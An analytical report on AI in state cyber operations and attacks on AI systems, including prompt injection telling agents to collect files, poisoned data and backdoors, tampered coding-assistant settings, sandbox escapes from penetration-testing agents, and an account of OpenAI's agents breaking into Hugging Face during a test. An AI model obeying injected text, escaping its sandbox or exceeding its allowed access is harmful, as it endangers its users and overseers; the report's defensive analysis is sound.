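The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether an AI agent can attack a whole network from start to finish by itself. It uses a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks. The range imitates a company's network, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average and completed it in one attempt out of ten. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

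An agent that improves by a few percentage points per step can go from rarely finishing a long attack to usually finishing it. If every step is equally difficult and a single failure ends the attempt, an agent that completes each step with probability p finishes a 32-step attack with probability p³². It needs a p of about 0.93 to finish one attempt in ten and about 0.987 to finish 65 percent of attempts. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

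Because there were only ten attempts, the one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from these models.

Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Open-weight models therefore seem closer to the leading models at working through a weakly defended network than at building difficult exploits.

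AI models have quickly become better at cyber attacks. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on a simulated attack on a large organisation. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none had finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

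AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, according to CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. The institute has estimated that it doubles about every eight months and, more recently, every 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, the length would grow about 2.8 times in one year and 8 times in two. At the more recent rate, it would grow about 5.9 times in one year and about 34 times in two, so long-range forecasts depend heavily on which estimate is used.

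If models could complete one-hour tasks in mid-2025, the slower rate implies that they could complete tasks of about three hours a year later, and the faster rate implies about six hours. By then the strongest models were completing AISI's 20-hour range more than half the time. But the range is a chain of shorter tasks, so an agent that can do each of them and keep track of its progress never has to solve a single 20-hour problem. The result therefore does not prove that progress was faster than the faster rate.

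The range has no active defenders. In a real network, someone might notice a burst of failed sign-ins, disconnect a machine or reset the stolen passwords. An agent on the range loses nothing by setting off alarms, and the NCSC found that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Even account lockouts, a simple defence, stopped almost all of Storm-0940's password guesses. A spy also has to recognise which documents matter and may need to stay hidden for months. The results are good evidence that agents can get through a poorly watched network, but much weaker evidence of how they would do against a ministry with a competent security team.

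### From patch to exploit

When a software maker releases a patch to fix a flaw, it also reveals where the flaw was. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old code with the new, and that the changed lines tend to point to the mistake. The flaw stays open on every machine without the patch. Security specialists call a flaw that already has a patch an n-day, to distinguish it from a zero-day. Comparing versions is slow, tedious work for a person, but it suits a language model because there is little to read, mainly the two versions of the code and the maker's notes on the change.

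In November 2026 Google reported that it had found a system that could discover and exploit software flaws by itself. The system, a framework called exploit_agent, was connected to several language models and sat on a server that an operator had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how exploit_agent compared popular web applications before and after patches, looked for the flaw that had been fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims.

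The configuration file contained comments in Russian, one of which described exploit_agent as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not said who the operator was, and no published evidence connects the system to a government. But states could copy the method, and the models and software versions it needs are easy to get.

ETV Bharat reports that the system could turn a new patch into an attack within hours. How much this matters depends on how quickly owners install patches. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h days. The share still unpatched after t days is then 2^(−t/h). The table gives this share for two made-up groups of owners and two attackers.

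| Exploit ready after | Owners who patch half of the remaining machines every day | Owners who patch half every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 3% still open | 78% still open |
| 6 hours | 84% still open | 99% still open |

The slow patchers are 25 times as exposed as the fast ones against the slower attacker, but only about 1.2 times as exposed against the faster one. The gap shrinks because the slow patchers were already mostly exposed, so the extra speed mainly affects the fast patchers. To get back to 3 percent exposure, the fast patchers would have to speed up as much as the attacker did, patching half of their remaining unpatched machines every 72 minutes instead of every day.

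The response to React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use, shows how fast owners can patch. According to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025), the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for weaknesses, detected 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December 2025 and 28,964 two days later. If all of the difference came from patching, half of the remaining machines got the fix about every 1.4 days. But Amazon had seen attack attempts from servers associated with Chinese groups within hours of the flaw's disclosure. The report does not connect those attempts to AI. State groups could apparently already attack within hours when a flaw was easy to exploit, so AI may mainly help them exploit harder flaws, and help less skilled groups attack, at the same speed.

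Other attacks in 2026 came days after a flaw was disclosed. In late August, attackers exploited two linked flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers used AI to make working exploits within a day, according to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, and four days after the disclosure an attacker who probably used AI targeted hundreds of organisations. One group exploited a flaw in the remote access software BeyondTrust within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

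Google's wider figures point to faster exploitation but do not isolate the effect of AI. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The number it rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods. Google suggests that most of the growth came from n-days and that AI may have made them easier to exploit. But monthly disclosures of new flaws also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers had far more flaws to choose from. They exploited only 0.23 percent of those that became public in 2026.

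Zero-day exploits rose to 22 in August 2026, from a monthly average of 8 in 2025. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* gives the 2026 average as 11. If that average covers January to August, the earlier months averaged between nine and ten, so most of the rise happened in a single month, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Patch comparison cannot explain the rise, because a zero-day has no patch to compare.

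AI can also help attackers find zero-days. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have stopped them. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step sign-in, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred AI's role partly from the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. The case doesn't show how many of August's 22 zero-days were found with AI's help.

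### How states get access to models

The simplest way to get an AI model's help with an attack is to use a commercial account and give a false story. APT31, a Chinese group, claimed to be a security researcher when it had Gemini analyse flaws and write test plans. Other users have claimed to be taking part in hacking contests, and in November 2025 Google reported attackers who posed as students. These stories can work for the same reason that GTG-1002's did. Steve Miller, who leads Google's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that such attempts do not always succeed.

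Providers close the accounts they catch, so attackers replace or disguise their accounts. Google has seen attackers automate registration, abuse free trials and rotate through accounts. The Romanian outlet DCNews reports that North Korean IT workers created fictitious accounts on a large scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a suspected Chinese group connected to Claude Code through third-party relay services and used it during an intrusion. A relay passes on requests from many people, which makes it harder for the provider to tell who sent each one. Other attackers steal access that someone else paid for.

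Even then, the provider has some control as long as the model runs on its computers. It loses that control when a state obtains the weights. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why each of the usual safeguards then fails. Filters and account monitoring are part of the provider's service, so someone running a downloaded copy can avoid them. The refusals do come with the weights, but cheap retraining on a small set of examples is enough to remove them. The developer also cannot update a downloaded copy. In the AISI tests, Kimi K3 attempted attacks without anyone needing to remove its refusals first.

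Open models are somewhat weaker than the leading models. In December 2025 AISI estimated that open models caught up within four to eight months, and in July 2026 it estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. A safeguard on the best commercial model therefore keeps an ability from a determined state for perhaps half a year. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leading model can.

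*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a Chinese-linked group that spies on North American medical and military research, of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Prompts sent to a model run this way never reach a commercial provider, so no provider can monitor them. But the victim might notice the extra computing work or the bill for it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so a group that wants to stay hidden on someone else's machines probably has to use a much smaller model.

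China has its own data centres and domestic companies that publish capable open-weight models, so it can run AI without relying on foreign providers. TrendAI argues that sanctions and a weak power supply keep the most advanced AI out of reach inside North Korea, so its groups rely on overseas servers and other people's models. American and allied companies can disrupt that arrangement more easily than they can disrupt a model running on the Chinese government's own computers.

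Local models also leave investigators with less evidence. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort told Infosecurity Magazine that researchers who studied a campaign against organisations in Taiwan could not tell which model its agents used. If the more careful groups move to local models, the accounts that AI companies detect will increasingly belong to less careful groups.

### What limits the gain

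AI models still invent results. On 21 October 2026 the makers of the programming language PHP released fixes for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work soon appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. Attackers who rely on AI also have to check its output, as the operators of GTG-1002 found when Claude invented credentials.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that such failures hardly matter, because agents that try thousands of targets cheaply need only a few successes to make a profit. But they assume an attacker who wants money, can accept any victim and has no special state capabilities. A state that wants a particular ministry's plans gains nothing from breaking into a thousand small businesses, unless one of them is connected to the ministry. The argument fits North Korea's thefts and bulk collection of data better than it fits most espionage.

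A noisy intrusion is a bigger problem for spies than for criminals. A criminal who already has the money loses little when the victim finds the intrusion, but a spy loses months or years of future access and may reveal methods that work elsewhere. Early in 2026 Hultquist told CyberScoop that some espionage groups might therefore have little use for the speed and scale of agents, and that AI would on average help small criminal groups more than states. In November, Google still found that the new frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them.

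Some spies use AI hacking tools despite the risk of detection. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda both used ARTEX against hundreds of targets, and Google saw attackers use a similar tool, CAIRN, against the American aerospace industry. These groups may expect defenders to catch most of their intrusions but miss a few. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models behind them improve.

F6 had not seen a fully autonomous attack in real conditions, and its head of attack research said that such attacks are difficult and take a lot of resources. Exploit_agent does not necessarily contradict this. It automatically developed an exploit from a patch and launched it, but Google's published findings do not show that it then explored a network, chose what was valuable and took it without help. A person also had to build it and decide which kinds of software to attack.

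States were also skilled at cyber operations before they had AI. UNC6508's earlier campaign began in September 2023 and lasted until at least November 2025, and the group stayed undetected in its victims' networks for more than a year. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026) describes malware that waited for administrators to upgrade a medical research database and then inserted itself into the new version. The group later set up a rule that forwarded emails containing chosen keywords to an account it controlled. Spelling mistakes in the keywords suggested that people maintained the list by hand. The article does not mention AI. AI may let a group this capable run more operations at once without improving each one much. A less skilled group could gain much more.

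### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws, repair them and investigate intrusions, and Woodward and Rogoyski give several examples. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. By the end of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge that year, systems could find and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. Companies that monitor networks for customers report that AI has cut some investigations from hours to minutes.

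IBM's annual survey found that organisations with extensive security AI and automation saved more than $2 million per breach on average. This figure probably overstates the tools' effect, because organisations that can afford them tend to have better security in other ways too.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if they install the fixes. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers direct their agents. Each fix also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after it to locate the flaw. An AI research agent discovered the BeyondTrust flaw that six groups of attackers exploited within a week of its disclosure. The discovery protected customers who patched in time and may have exposed the others, though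 attackers might eventually have found the flaw anyway.

Attackers can also tolerate mistakes that defenders cannot. An AI-written exploit that fails on nine machines and works on the tenth still gives the attacker access, but a hospital will stop installing patches automatically if an AI-written patch breaks one in ten of its systems. Defenders therefore have to test their changes, which still takes time even with AI. Their main advantage is that they own the network. They can see its design, restrict what each account may do and watch for behaviour that should never happen, and none of this depends on finding a particular flaw before an attacker does.

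Expert opinion is divided. Microsoft concluded in its 2026 report on digital defence that AI had given attackers the advantage, and urged organisations to invest in matching them. Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits if organisations follow this advice. But the NCSC argues that AI can be a net benefit to security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. It has proposed a system called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses while others defended systems in real time.

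AI probably adds more to attacks on some organisations than on others. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on Rebecca Slayton's 2017 argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each side to build and manage its capabilities. A large technology company can pay for the best models and for engineers to act on what they find. A small hospital with old software faces the same improved attackers but may have no one to install a patch outside working hours. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI mostly helps attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and does not yet get them into well-maintained networks. This should reassure organisations that maintain their systems well, but many do not, including some that governments depend on.

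Defenders may also have less reliable access to the best models than attackers do. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Hospitals, banks and allied governments that had built that model into their defences would have been without it for almost three weeks, while a state group running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it.

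## How AI systems themselves are attacked

An attacker may want an AI model itself, the information that passes through it, an agent's access to other systems, or the expensive computers that AI runs on. Most recorded attacks target the software and accounts around a model. In May 2026 Google wrote that attackers had found no breakthrough way past the core security of the leading models. Instead, they used older methods, such as tampering with the software that connects a model to other programs. Criminals and companies carried out many of the recorded attacks, so these cases often provide little evidence of what states do.

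### Stealing models and research

To steal a model's weights, an intruder needs access to the computers that store them and a way to send out a large file unnoticed. Even a very large model can be copied in hours or days. For example, the publicly available model Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes. Copying that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours, or 13 days if the intruder uses only a hundredth of the capacity to avoid standing out. The specialised models that companies train for themselves are often much smaller, and a 10-gigabyte model would take less than a minute and a half at full speed.

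Criminals have stolen specialised models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026, in which attackers stole models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* gives two examples. A healthcare organisation lost its own AI models, AI research data and drug research, and a company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts and model scripts. Neither article reports the theft of a leading general-purpose model.

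The clearest case involving a state-linked group is UNC6508, the group that forwarded itself emails containing chosen keywords. It specifically sought proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine calls it a Chinese nation-state actor, while SecurityWeek uses the looser term "PRC-nexus", which leaves its tie to the government unclear. Research notes can't be run like model weights, but they are small enough to steal by email and could save a rival laboratory months of failed experiments.

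There is less evidence of state hackers attacking the leading models directly. In February, Google (2026) reported that it had not seen any such attack on frontier models or generative AI products by an advanced persistent threat group, the industry's term for well-resourced intruders who usually work for a state. Google sees a lot of hacking, but it cannot see everything inside its competitors' networks. A developer whose model weights were stolen might not notice, or might not disclose the theft.

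Spies also target AI experts. The security company Proofpoint found that TA419, a China-aligned group, had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Infosecurity Magazine describes the aim as insight into AI development, but the campaign was probably more useful for following American policy than for building a model. Policy specialists rarely have model weights or code, and their emails are more likely to contain draft rules and advice to officials.

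### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions x₁, …, xₙ and records its answers y₁, …, yₙ. Training then adjusts the new model's weights, θ, to make those answers as probable as possible. A common way to do this is to minimise

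−Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new model gives answer yᵢ to question xᵢ. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model against that company's rules.

The copier does not get the original weights. The new model imitates the old one on the kinds of questions in the training set and may do much worse on others. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by US Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants, claims that surprisingly few queries can produce a good copy of many kinds of model. This may be true of a simple system that sorts images into categories, but the reported campaigns against large language models have used enormous numbers of queries.

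In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three AI laboratories in China had sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Using so many accounts can help such a campaign avoid attention, because a million queries spread evenly over 24,000 accounts is only about 42 per account, which would not look unusual for a regular customer. Google's models have faced even larger campaigns. ITmedia reports that one used more than 100 million prompts, and that attackers spread their queries over thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

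The actors in Anthropic's case were companies. Infosecurity Magazine includes the case in an article about Chinese state hackers but reports no evidence that the government ordered or organised the campaign. Chinese AI companies have an ordinary commercial reason to copy a stronger competitor. In February, Google described frequent extraction attempts by private organisations around the world and called them a form of corporate espionage. The Chinese government might benefit from the campaign, but showing that it was involved would require separate evidence, such as instructions from an agency or servers that a known state group also used.

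Distillation could still help state hackers indirectly. If a laboratory trains an open-weight model on a closed model's answers, anyone who downloads the open model gets some of the closed model's ability. It is unclear how much of open models' hacking skill comes from distillation.

### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker who can influence a model's training data, for instance through a contractor that labels it, can add examples that teach the model to make a particular mistake whenever a chosen trigger appears. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that such a model can behave normally on everything else, so ordinary tests do not reveal the fault. A poisoned model that inspects machine parts, for example, might catch defects as usual but approve any part with a certain mark on it.

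Someone with access to the finished weights can get a similar result by editing them. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* describes research in which changing a handful of a large model's weights caused targeted errors that were almost impossible to detect. Many developers start from a model that somebody else built and inherit any fault in it. One altered model could therefore affect many products, though further training by each developer might weaken the fault.

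This evidence comes from researchers. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that states will use poisoning and altered models, but it cites no case of a state doing so. Such attacks would be hard to discover, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Tampered tools for programmers

Tampering with the software around AI models is much better documented. The most prominent attacker is TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. In late March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from many providers. The group planted malware that stole passwords and access keys from the systems other organisations used to build their software, then made money from the stolen credentials through ransomware and extortion gangs.

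LiteLLM was an attractive target because its users give it their keys to AI services. Google warned that a thief could use those keys to get further into a victim's network, or use the victim's own AI systems to find and collect sensitive files. Google did not report that TeamPCP had used a victim's AI systems this way.

TeamPCP also exploited programmers' reliance on coding assistants. Programmers build much of their software from free packages written by others, and an assistant may suggest which to use. DCNews reports that the group altered the descriptive data attached to some packages so that AI tools would recommend malicious ones. A programmer who accepts the suggestion installs the attacker's code. Google thinks AI assistants have sped up programming and probably reduced how much people check outside packages, which would make this trick more effective. DCNews does not say how many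 programmers followed a bad recommendation.

The group can also attack without a recommendation, by using its malware, Dustmaker, to hide files in the folders that a coding assistant reads when it works on a project. These files make the assistant run the attacker's commands, even though the programmer has not run anything suspicious. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Dustmaker also steals credentials, which the group can use to publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. The group has released its malware openly, and Google expects others to copy its methods.

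A suspected North Korean group has used a similar approach. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* identifies it as Midnight Neptune, the group that approached cryptocurrency workers through fake recruiters. Once inside a company, the group changed the Claude Code settings in the company's internal code repositories. The new settings could trigger the download of a back door when a developer started the assistant. Claude's trained refusals would offer little protection, because a settings file, not the model, apparently triggered the download.

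Attackers can also target AI agents through add-ons. In February 2026 VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that looked like useful "skills" but contained hidden commands. OpenClaw has extensive access to its user's computer, so a malicious add-on could search for private data and send it out. Google described the method as opportunistic and did not attribute the add-ons to a state.

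### Prompt injection

Prompt injection requires less access than tampering with software, because the attacker only has to put text where an AI system will read it. In October 2026, F6 found a Russian-language document disguised as a notice. According to CNews, it contained a command for the victim's AI agent to collect certain types of file from the device and put them in a specified folder. Information about the collected files then went to the attackers' server.

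F6 considered this the work of an organised hacking group, but could not attribute it to a known group or to a state. The attack works only if the victim lets an agent read the document and handle files. CNews does not report how many agents, if any, obeyed the command. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit injected commands are mostly ineffective against modern models, which can recognise them. However, an attacker who sends a document to many people may reach some who use weaker models.

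TeamPCP used prompt injection to try to stop an AI system from working. Some security scanners use a language model to look for malicious code. Comments in Dustmaker's code contained extreme requests that seemed designed to trigger the model's safety refusals. If the model refused to continue, the scanner would not finish analysing the malware, even though it was otherwise running normally. ITmedia describes this as an attempt and does not report how often it succeeded.

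Intruders may also take over AI agents that a victim already uses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Chinese groups have done this to move around networks, because an approved agent's activity attracts less suspicion than a new hacking tool. Its example is a suspected Chinese group, possibly Earth Lamia, that reached Claude Code through relay services. This example does not fit the claim well, because the group seems to have brought its own access to the model, even if the program was already on the victim's computer.

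### Stolen computing power

Running a capable model is expensive, so criminals steal access to it. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The thief needs a victim's cloud password or an access key, which programmers sometimes accidentally expose. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports cases from 2026 in finance, retail, transport and technology. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and total losses reached $1 million in some cases.

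Underground shops sell this access by sending customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts. IT-Administrator reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Some shops also sell access to models with their safeguards disabled. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand grew faster than supply.

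The theft can also cut the owner off from the service. Suppose a hospital limits its AI spending to $10,000 a day. A thief spending at a rate of $100,000 a day would reach that limit in less than two and a half hours, and the hospital's own requests would then fail until the next day. Without a limit, the hospital could keep working but would have to deal with the bill. The outage in this example is a side effect of the theft, but an attacker could use the same method to cause one deliberately.

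Some attackers also use their victims' computing power. In April 2026 investigators found that intruders had taken over an organisation's cloud account just to start powerful AI chips at its expense, according to DCNews. Those attackers are unidentified, but UNC6508, which stole AI research from other organisations, did something similar when it ran a local model on its victims' machines. For spies, avoiding a commercial provider's monitoring probably matters more than the free computing.

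IT-Administrator reports that China-linked groups have misused an AI provider's file storage to move stolen data out of a victim's network. The transfers may be hard to notice at a company whose staff send files to the same provider every day.

### Overload and sabotage

An attacker can try to cause an outage by flooding an AI service with requests, as with any website. AI systems are also vulnerable to requests that look normal but take an unusual amount of computing. If each of these requests took 50 times as much computing as an average one, an attacker could roughly double the load on a service by making 2 percent of its requests. Small Wars Journal lists this kind of attack among the threats to military systems.

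Pleasants also describes an attack on the software that distributes work among a data centre's chips, using measurements of how busy and how hot each machine is. An intruder who falsified these measurements could make the software send more work to machines that were already overheating, while the average for the whole centre still looked normal. The intruder would need access deep inside the centre's management systems. The article cites no real case of either attack.

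The electricity, cooling and communications that a data centre needs may be easier to attack than the centre itself. Such an attack would require the kind of access that Volt Typhoon has had to energy and water networks. A data centre with its own generators could keep running through a short power cut, but a long loss of cooling would force its owner to shut it down. Cutting the network connection would stop people from using a model even if every machine were intact. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to switch the system off without damaging anything.

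Criminals who steal computing power want the systems they use to keep running, and spies usually want the systems they watch to keep running too. A state preparing for war may want an outage, but it has good reason to wait until the war starts. The scarcity of sabotage in recorded attacks on AI systems therefore gives little assurance about how states would behave in a conflict.

### Why an attacking agent is itself exposed

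An AI agent that breaks into networks is vulnerable in much the same way as the agents that companies use. It has to read web pages, files and error messages that the target's owner controls, so an owner who expects such an agent can plant content in them to exploit it. The agent also has broad privileges on the attacker's own systems, because hacking requires it to run commands, open network connections and handle unfamiliar programs.

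Pasquini and his colleagues, most of them at the security company Cracken, tested how well this works. They studied 12 popular open-source tools that use AI agents for penetration testing. For their main experiment, they rebuilt ten of them in a common test system and ran each with six leading models, three American and three Chinese. They told the agents to look for weaknesses in a target that was really a decoy. They used three decoys and ran each combination of tool, model and decoy once, for a total of 180 runs.

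Each decoy offered the agent a program that it seemed to need to finish its job. The program worked, but the researchers had planted a flaw in it that let the decoy's owner run commands on the agent's machine. It contained no instructions to the agent and no openly malicious code. The agents inspected the program, found nothing wrong and ran it.

The method worked in 176 of the 180 runs, or 97.8 percent. In the other four, the model refused the hacking task at the start. The method therefore worked on every agent that began the task, including those running on the strongest models. The agents had a general warning that the environment was untrusted, but it did not help.

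Most of the tools keep the agent in a sandbox, a separate area meant to contain any damage, so a decoy's owner who can run commands there does not immediately control the whole computer. The researchers turned on each tool's strongest security options and examined how far an attacker could get. Three of the 12 tools had no sandbox, so the attacker would take over the operator's computer at once. The researchers escaped the sandbox in seven of the other nine, which meant an attacker could reach the operator's computer through ten of the 12 tools. The designers had often let the agent change files that more trusted parts of the tool relied on, or reach internal services that required no password.

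An attacker could do damage without escaping the sandbox. From most of the tools, the researchers could steal the operator's keys to AI models. They could also make a captured agent attack somebody else. If that happened to a state's agent, investigators might follow its traces and blame the wrong government. Nobody has reported such a case, but the possibility is another reason to be careful about attributing attacks based only on tools and servers.

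The 97.8 percent figure may be too high for real operations. The same team designed all three decoys, and an agent in a large network would find many other things to investigate. Cracken also benefits from showing that the method works, because it has released a defensive decoy system based on it. But the decoys required no knowledge of the agent or its operator, and real attackers use some of the same 12 tools, including PentAGI and Strix. Kumari reports that somebody used a customised system based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026. Google reports that a suspected Chinese group used Strix against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. PentAGI was one of the ten tools that exposed the operator's computer. Strix did not expose it, but the researchers could still run commands inside its sandbox.

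The study did not cover ARTEX, so it is unclear whether a decoy would fool that tool's agents.

The agents in the experiment acted without human approval. The operators of GTG-1002 approved a few important decisions, but that might not have protected them, because an agent might have run a useful-looking program between those decisions without asking. Having a person check every program would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

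Pasquini and colleagues argue that the same weaknesses matter even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. An agent that misunderstands its task or invents a result could run something harmful, and with broad privileges it could do serious damage. A state that uses such agents therefore puts its own network at some risk, even if the target does not fight back.

### Attacks on military AI

Military AI systems are exposed to many of these attacks in principle. An enemy may also be able to fool one simply by changing what is in front of its sensors. The University of Edinburgh gives two civilian examples: a little graffiti on a road sign misled a driverless car, and coloured spectacles defeated facial recognition. A military system that identifies vehicles or predicts when an engine will fail could make similar mistakes. These results come from research, and an enemy on a battlefield would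 have less control over angle, light and distance than a researcher.

Writing in Small Wars Journal, Pleasants bases his case for urgency on Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence that has attacked Ukraine's power grid since 2015. In October 2022, Sandworm cut power while Russian missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities. After months of studying the grid's control systems, it used their own software to open circuit breakers. Pleasants argues that a state could do the same to the AI systems in American military logistics and supply chains by studying how they make decisions, getting into their management software and using it against them. He also points to China's military doctrine, which emphasises disabling an enemy's decision-making networks.

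Sandworm's attacks on the grid and academic research on deceiving AI models are both well documented, but the link between them is an inference. Pleasants calls Chinese military research into such attacks "plausibly underway" and cites no state attack on a deployed AI system. Since he is arguing that the danger is urgent, he would probably have mentioned one if he had known of it. He also describes American military AI as largely undefended, but he offers little evidence, and armed forces do not usually publish details of their defences.

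The analogy with Sandworm's power cut fits attacks on the software that manages a group of AI machines quite well, because an intruder there could give ordinary commands with predictable effects, as Sandworm did. It fits poisoned training data poorly, because the attacker has to act long before the model is in use, whereas Sandworm chose when to open the breakers. The fault then has to survive further training and testing, and the right trigger has to appear at the right time. A commander planning a missile strike could rely on that less easily than on a power cut.

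The closest documented cases involve spying on developers of military technology. UNC6508 targeted military research institutions, and GTG-20006 stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. If that system uses machine learning, as many do, the group could test camouflage against it until they found a kind that worked. Anthropic did not report that the group tried to deceive or disable the drones.

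Public reports would probably miss many attacks on military AI. An army that discovered an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would the attacker. An army might also fail to notice an attack, because a model that makes mistakes after being attacked can look much like a badly trained one.

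## How developers and governments harden AI systems

A developer that trains a model to find software flaws gives attackers a reason to steal the model's weights. The better the model is at hacking, the more protection its weights need. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general release with filters that block a wide range of hacking requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and is open only to invited users. A thief who took the weights of either one would have a model with no filters.

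On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then unreleased model, was "Critical" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened network and tool access, added encryption and other protection for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*,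 2026).

OpenAI tightened its security partly for fear of theft and partly because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in July. OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Many of the new controls protect against both the models themselves and outside attackers. For example, a sealed test environment stops a model from attacking outsiders and limits what an outsider who hijacks the model can reach. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

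### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and an armed break-in. They estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

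| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor sign-in, regular updates |
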